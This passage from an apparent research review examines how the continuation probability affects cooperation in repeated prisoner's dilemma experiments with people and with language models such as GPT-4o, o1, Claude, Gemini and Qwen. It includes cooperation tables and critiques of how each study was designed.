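How the experimenter creates δ makes some difference. Fréchette and Yuksel compared four methods at δ = 0.75, with one set of payoffs that allowed mutual cooperation as an equilibrium and another that did not. Two of the methods were the ordinary random stop and the block design. The other two began with guaranteed rounds in which payoffs shrank, followed in one by a random stop and in the other by a single coordination game that represented the future rounds.

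People cooperated more under the first set of payoffs with all four methods. The difference was largest with the ordinary random stop and smallest when a random stop followed the guaranteed rounds, although a risk-neutral player has the same incentives under both methods. The coordination game was meant to let players reward or punish earlier play, but their choices in it were largely unrelated to whether they had cooperated in the preceding round.

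A random end doesn't always produce more cooperation than a known end in games of the same average length. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no increase in public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Normann and Wallace found none in the prisoner's dilemma, but their players each played only one repeated game, and in a first game even a large change in δ has little effect.

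### Language models in Dal Bó's experiment

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's design with six language models in place of the students. The prompt gave either the continuation probability or the fixed number of rounds. They used Dal Bó's first set of payoffs, whereas the bottom row below, for people, combines both sets. All figures are percentages of cooperative moves:

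| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
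| All models | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |

Raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 crosses the thresholds for both grim trigger and tit-for-tat, so cooperation should rise over this step. But five of the six models cooperated less at 3/4 than at 1/2, and the sixth model's cooperation rose by less than one point.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to the presence of a future but not to how likely it is. The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero (δ = 0) as when it described a one-round game, though both games end after the first move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 percent to 100 percent. The models seem more likely to have been responding to the wording, an explanation Zheng and colleagues also suggest.

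Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost always defected. This is consistent with game theory, because mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ. But each model earned little more than 35 points a round against a copy of itself or a similar rival, when mutual cooperation would have earned it 65.

### Two models that respond differently

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* used the standard payoffs and told the models the stopping probability. Each began with two copies each of ten fixed rules, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and two copies of each of two language models. Rules that scored well gained copies over five phases. For the more advanced models, the rates of cooperation were:

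| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini's results fit the thresholds well. Tit-for-tat can be in equilibrium with itself at continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, and no cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.25. GPT-4o mini cooperated most often at 0.25, where cooperation was least justified, and it had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase.

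There was only one tournament for each condition, and the mix of opponents changed with δ. At δ = 0.25, the last phase had 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit-for-tat, so Gemini had few cooperators left to respond to. That can't explain most of its fall, because about three-quarters of all moves in this condition are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing what its rival does. Gemini must have opened with defection nearly every time. For the same reason, GPT-4o mini's 96 percent mostly measures how it opens, before a rival has given it any reason to retaliate.

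The models also wrote a reason for each move. Many of these reasons mention the chance of stopping, but the models didn't always weigh it correctly. In one match at δ = 0.75, Gemini defected against a generous tit-for-tat player that forgave 10 percent of defections. Its written reason was that a 25 percent chance of an ending favored short-term points. Against that rule, cooperating gives up at most 2 points and adds an average of 0.75 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.025 points in the next round, if Gemini cooperates then too. Gemini would therefore have done slightly better to cooperate, although it had seen only three of its rival's moves and couldn't have known the rule.

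### Two hundred guaranteed rounds

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of the open model Qwen 3.5-27B play each other under three procedures. In the first, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the rival's next move before choosing. In the third, it guessed the rival's whole strategy from the history, then simulated several strategies of its own against that strategy.

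The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −5, so cooperation could be an equilibrium when δ was at least 0.4. Each match had 200 guaranteed rounds, after which it continued with probability 0.75. Kang scored only rounds 190 to 200, in 20 matches for each procedure.

All three procedures scored 100 percent on the first measure, but it counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as equilibrium play, so it doesn't give a rate of cooperation. In a second test, the prompt described a cooperative strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds, and included an instruction to expect the rival to follow that strategy. Both copies cooperated in 99.5 percent of the scored rounds under the third procedure, and in none under the other two.

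A model that can cooperate when it plans ahead may fail to cooperate when it looks only one move ahead, even if it has good reason to expect cooperation. We can learn very little about δ from the experiment, because it used only one value and nearly every scored round was certain to be followed by another. Kang describes matched games of fixed length as a control, but the main results don't include them, so we can't tell from those results whether the random ending made any difference.

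*Coopshift* (2026) tests the effect of the future more directly, by changing the instructions for a single decision. Both prompts gave the same payoffs and the same invented history up to round 41. In one, the game would end after this round. In the other, there was a 99 percent chance of another round, the move would be visible in future rounds, and the goal was to earn the most points in the long run. Across seven games, the second prompt raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and the version of the model. Because the prompts differed in three ways, even a consistent rise would not have shown that the 99 percent chance was the cause.

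A model can cooperate at a high rate without responding to δ. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played with the standard payoffs, could exchange messages, and didn't know when the game would end. They had no δ to respond to, but they cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of moves through round fifteen.

The newest language models in the two experiments that varied δ came out in 2025, so current models may behave differently. Simpler programs that learn by trial and error do respond to δ. *Playing Against the Machine* describes a study by Kasberger and colleagues in which such programs' cooperation depended on δ and the payoffs much as people's does. However, the programs relied on win-stay lose-shift and other rules that people hardly ever use.

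### People playing against a model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos had people play seven games at δ = 0.8 against GPT-5.2 or another person. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger can each sustain cooperation when δ is at least 0.35. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the other player is at least 27 percent likely to be using one of these strategies.

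Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of games and almost never defected first. Tit-for-tat was its most common estimated rule in every condition, with a share of 47 to 90 percent. At these payoffs, a person playing against tit-for-tat can expect 150 points a game by always cooperating and 105 by always defecting. Even so, an estimated 40 percent of people who couldn't chat with the model always defected, and people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds.

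They did learn, with both sides cooperating in 34 percent of rounds in the first three games and 52 percent in the last three. But a single conversation before the first round had a much larger effect, raising people's own cooperation to 84 percent without any change in δ or the payoffs. In the conversation, they could learn what the other player intended to do, which cannot be learned from the thresholds.

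When people could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common estimated strategy against another person, at 40 percent. Against the language model, its estimated share was zero, and 40 percent of people appeared to cooperate unconditionally. People may treat a machine differently, or the model may have defected too rarely for anyone to tell which people would have retaliated.
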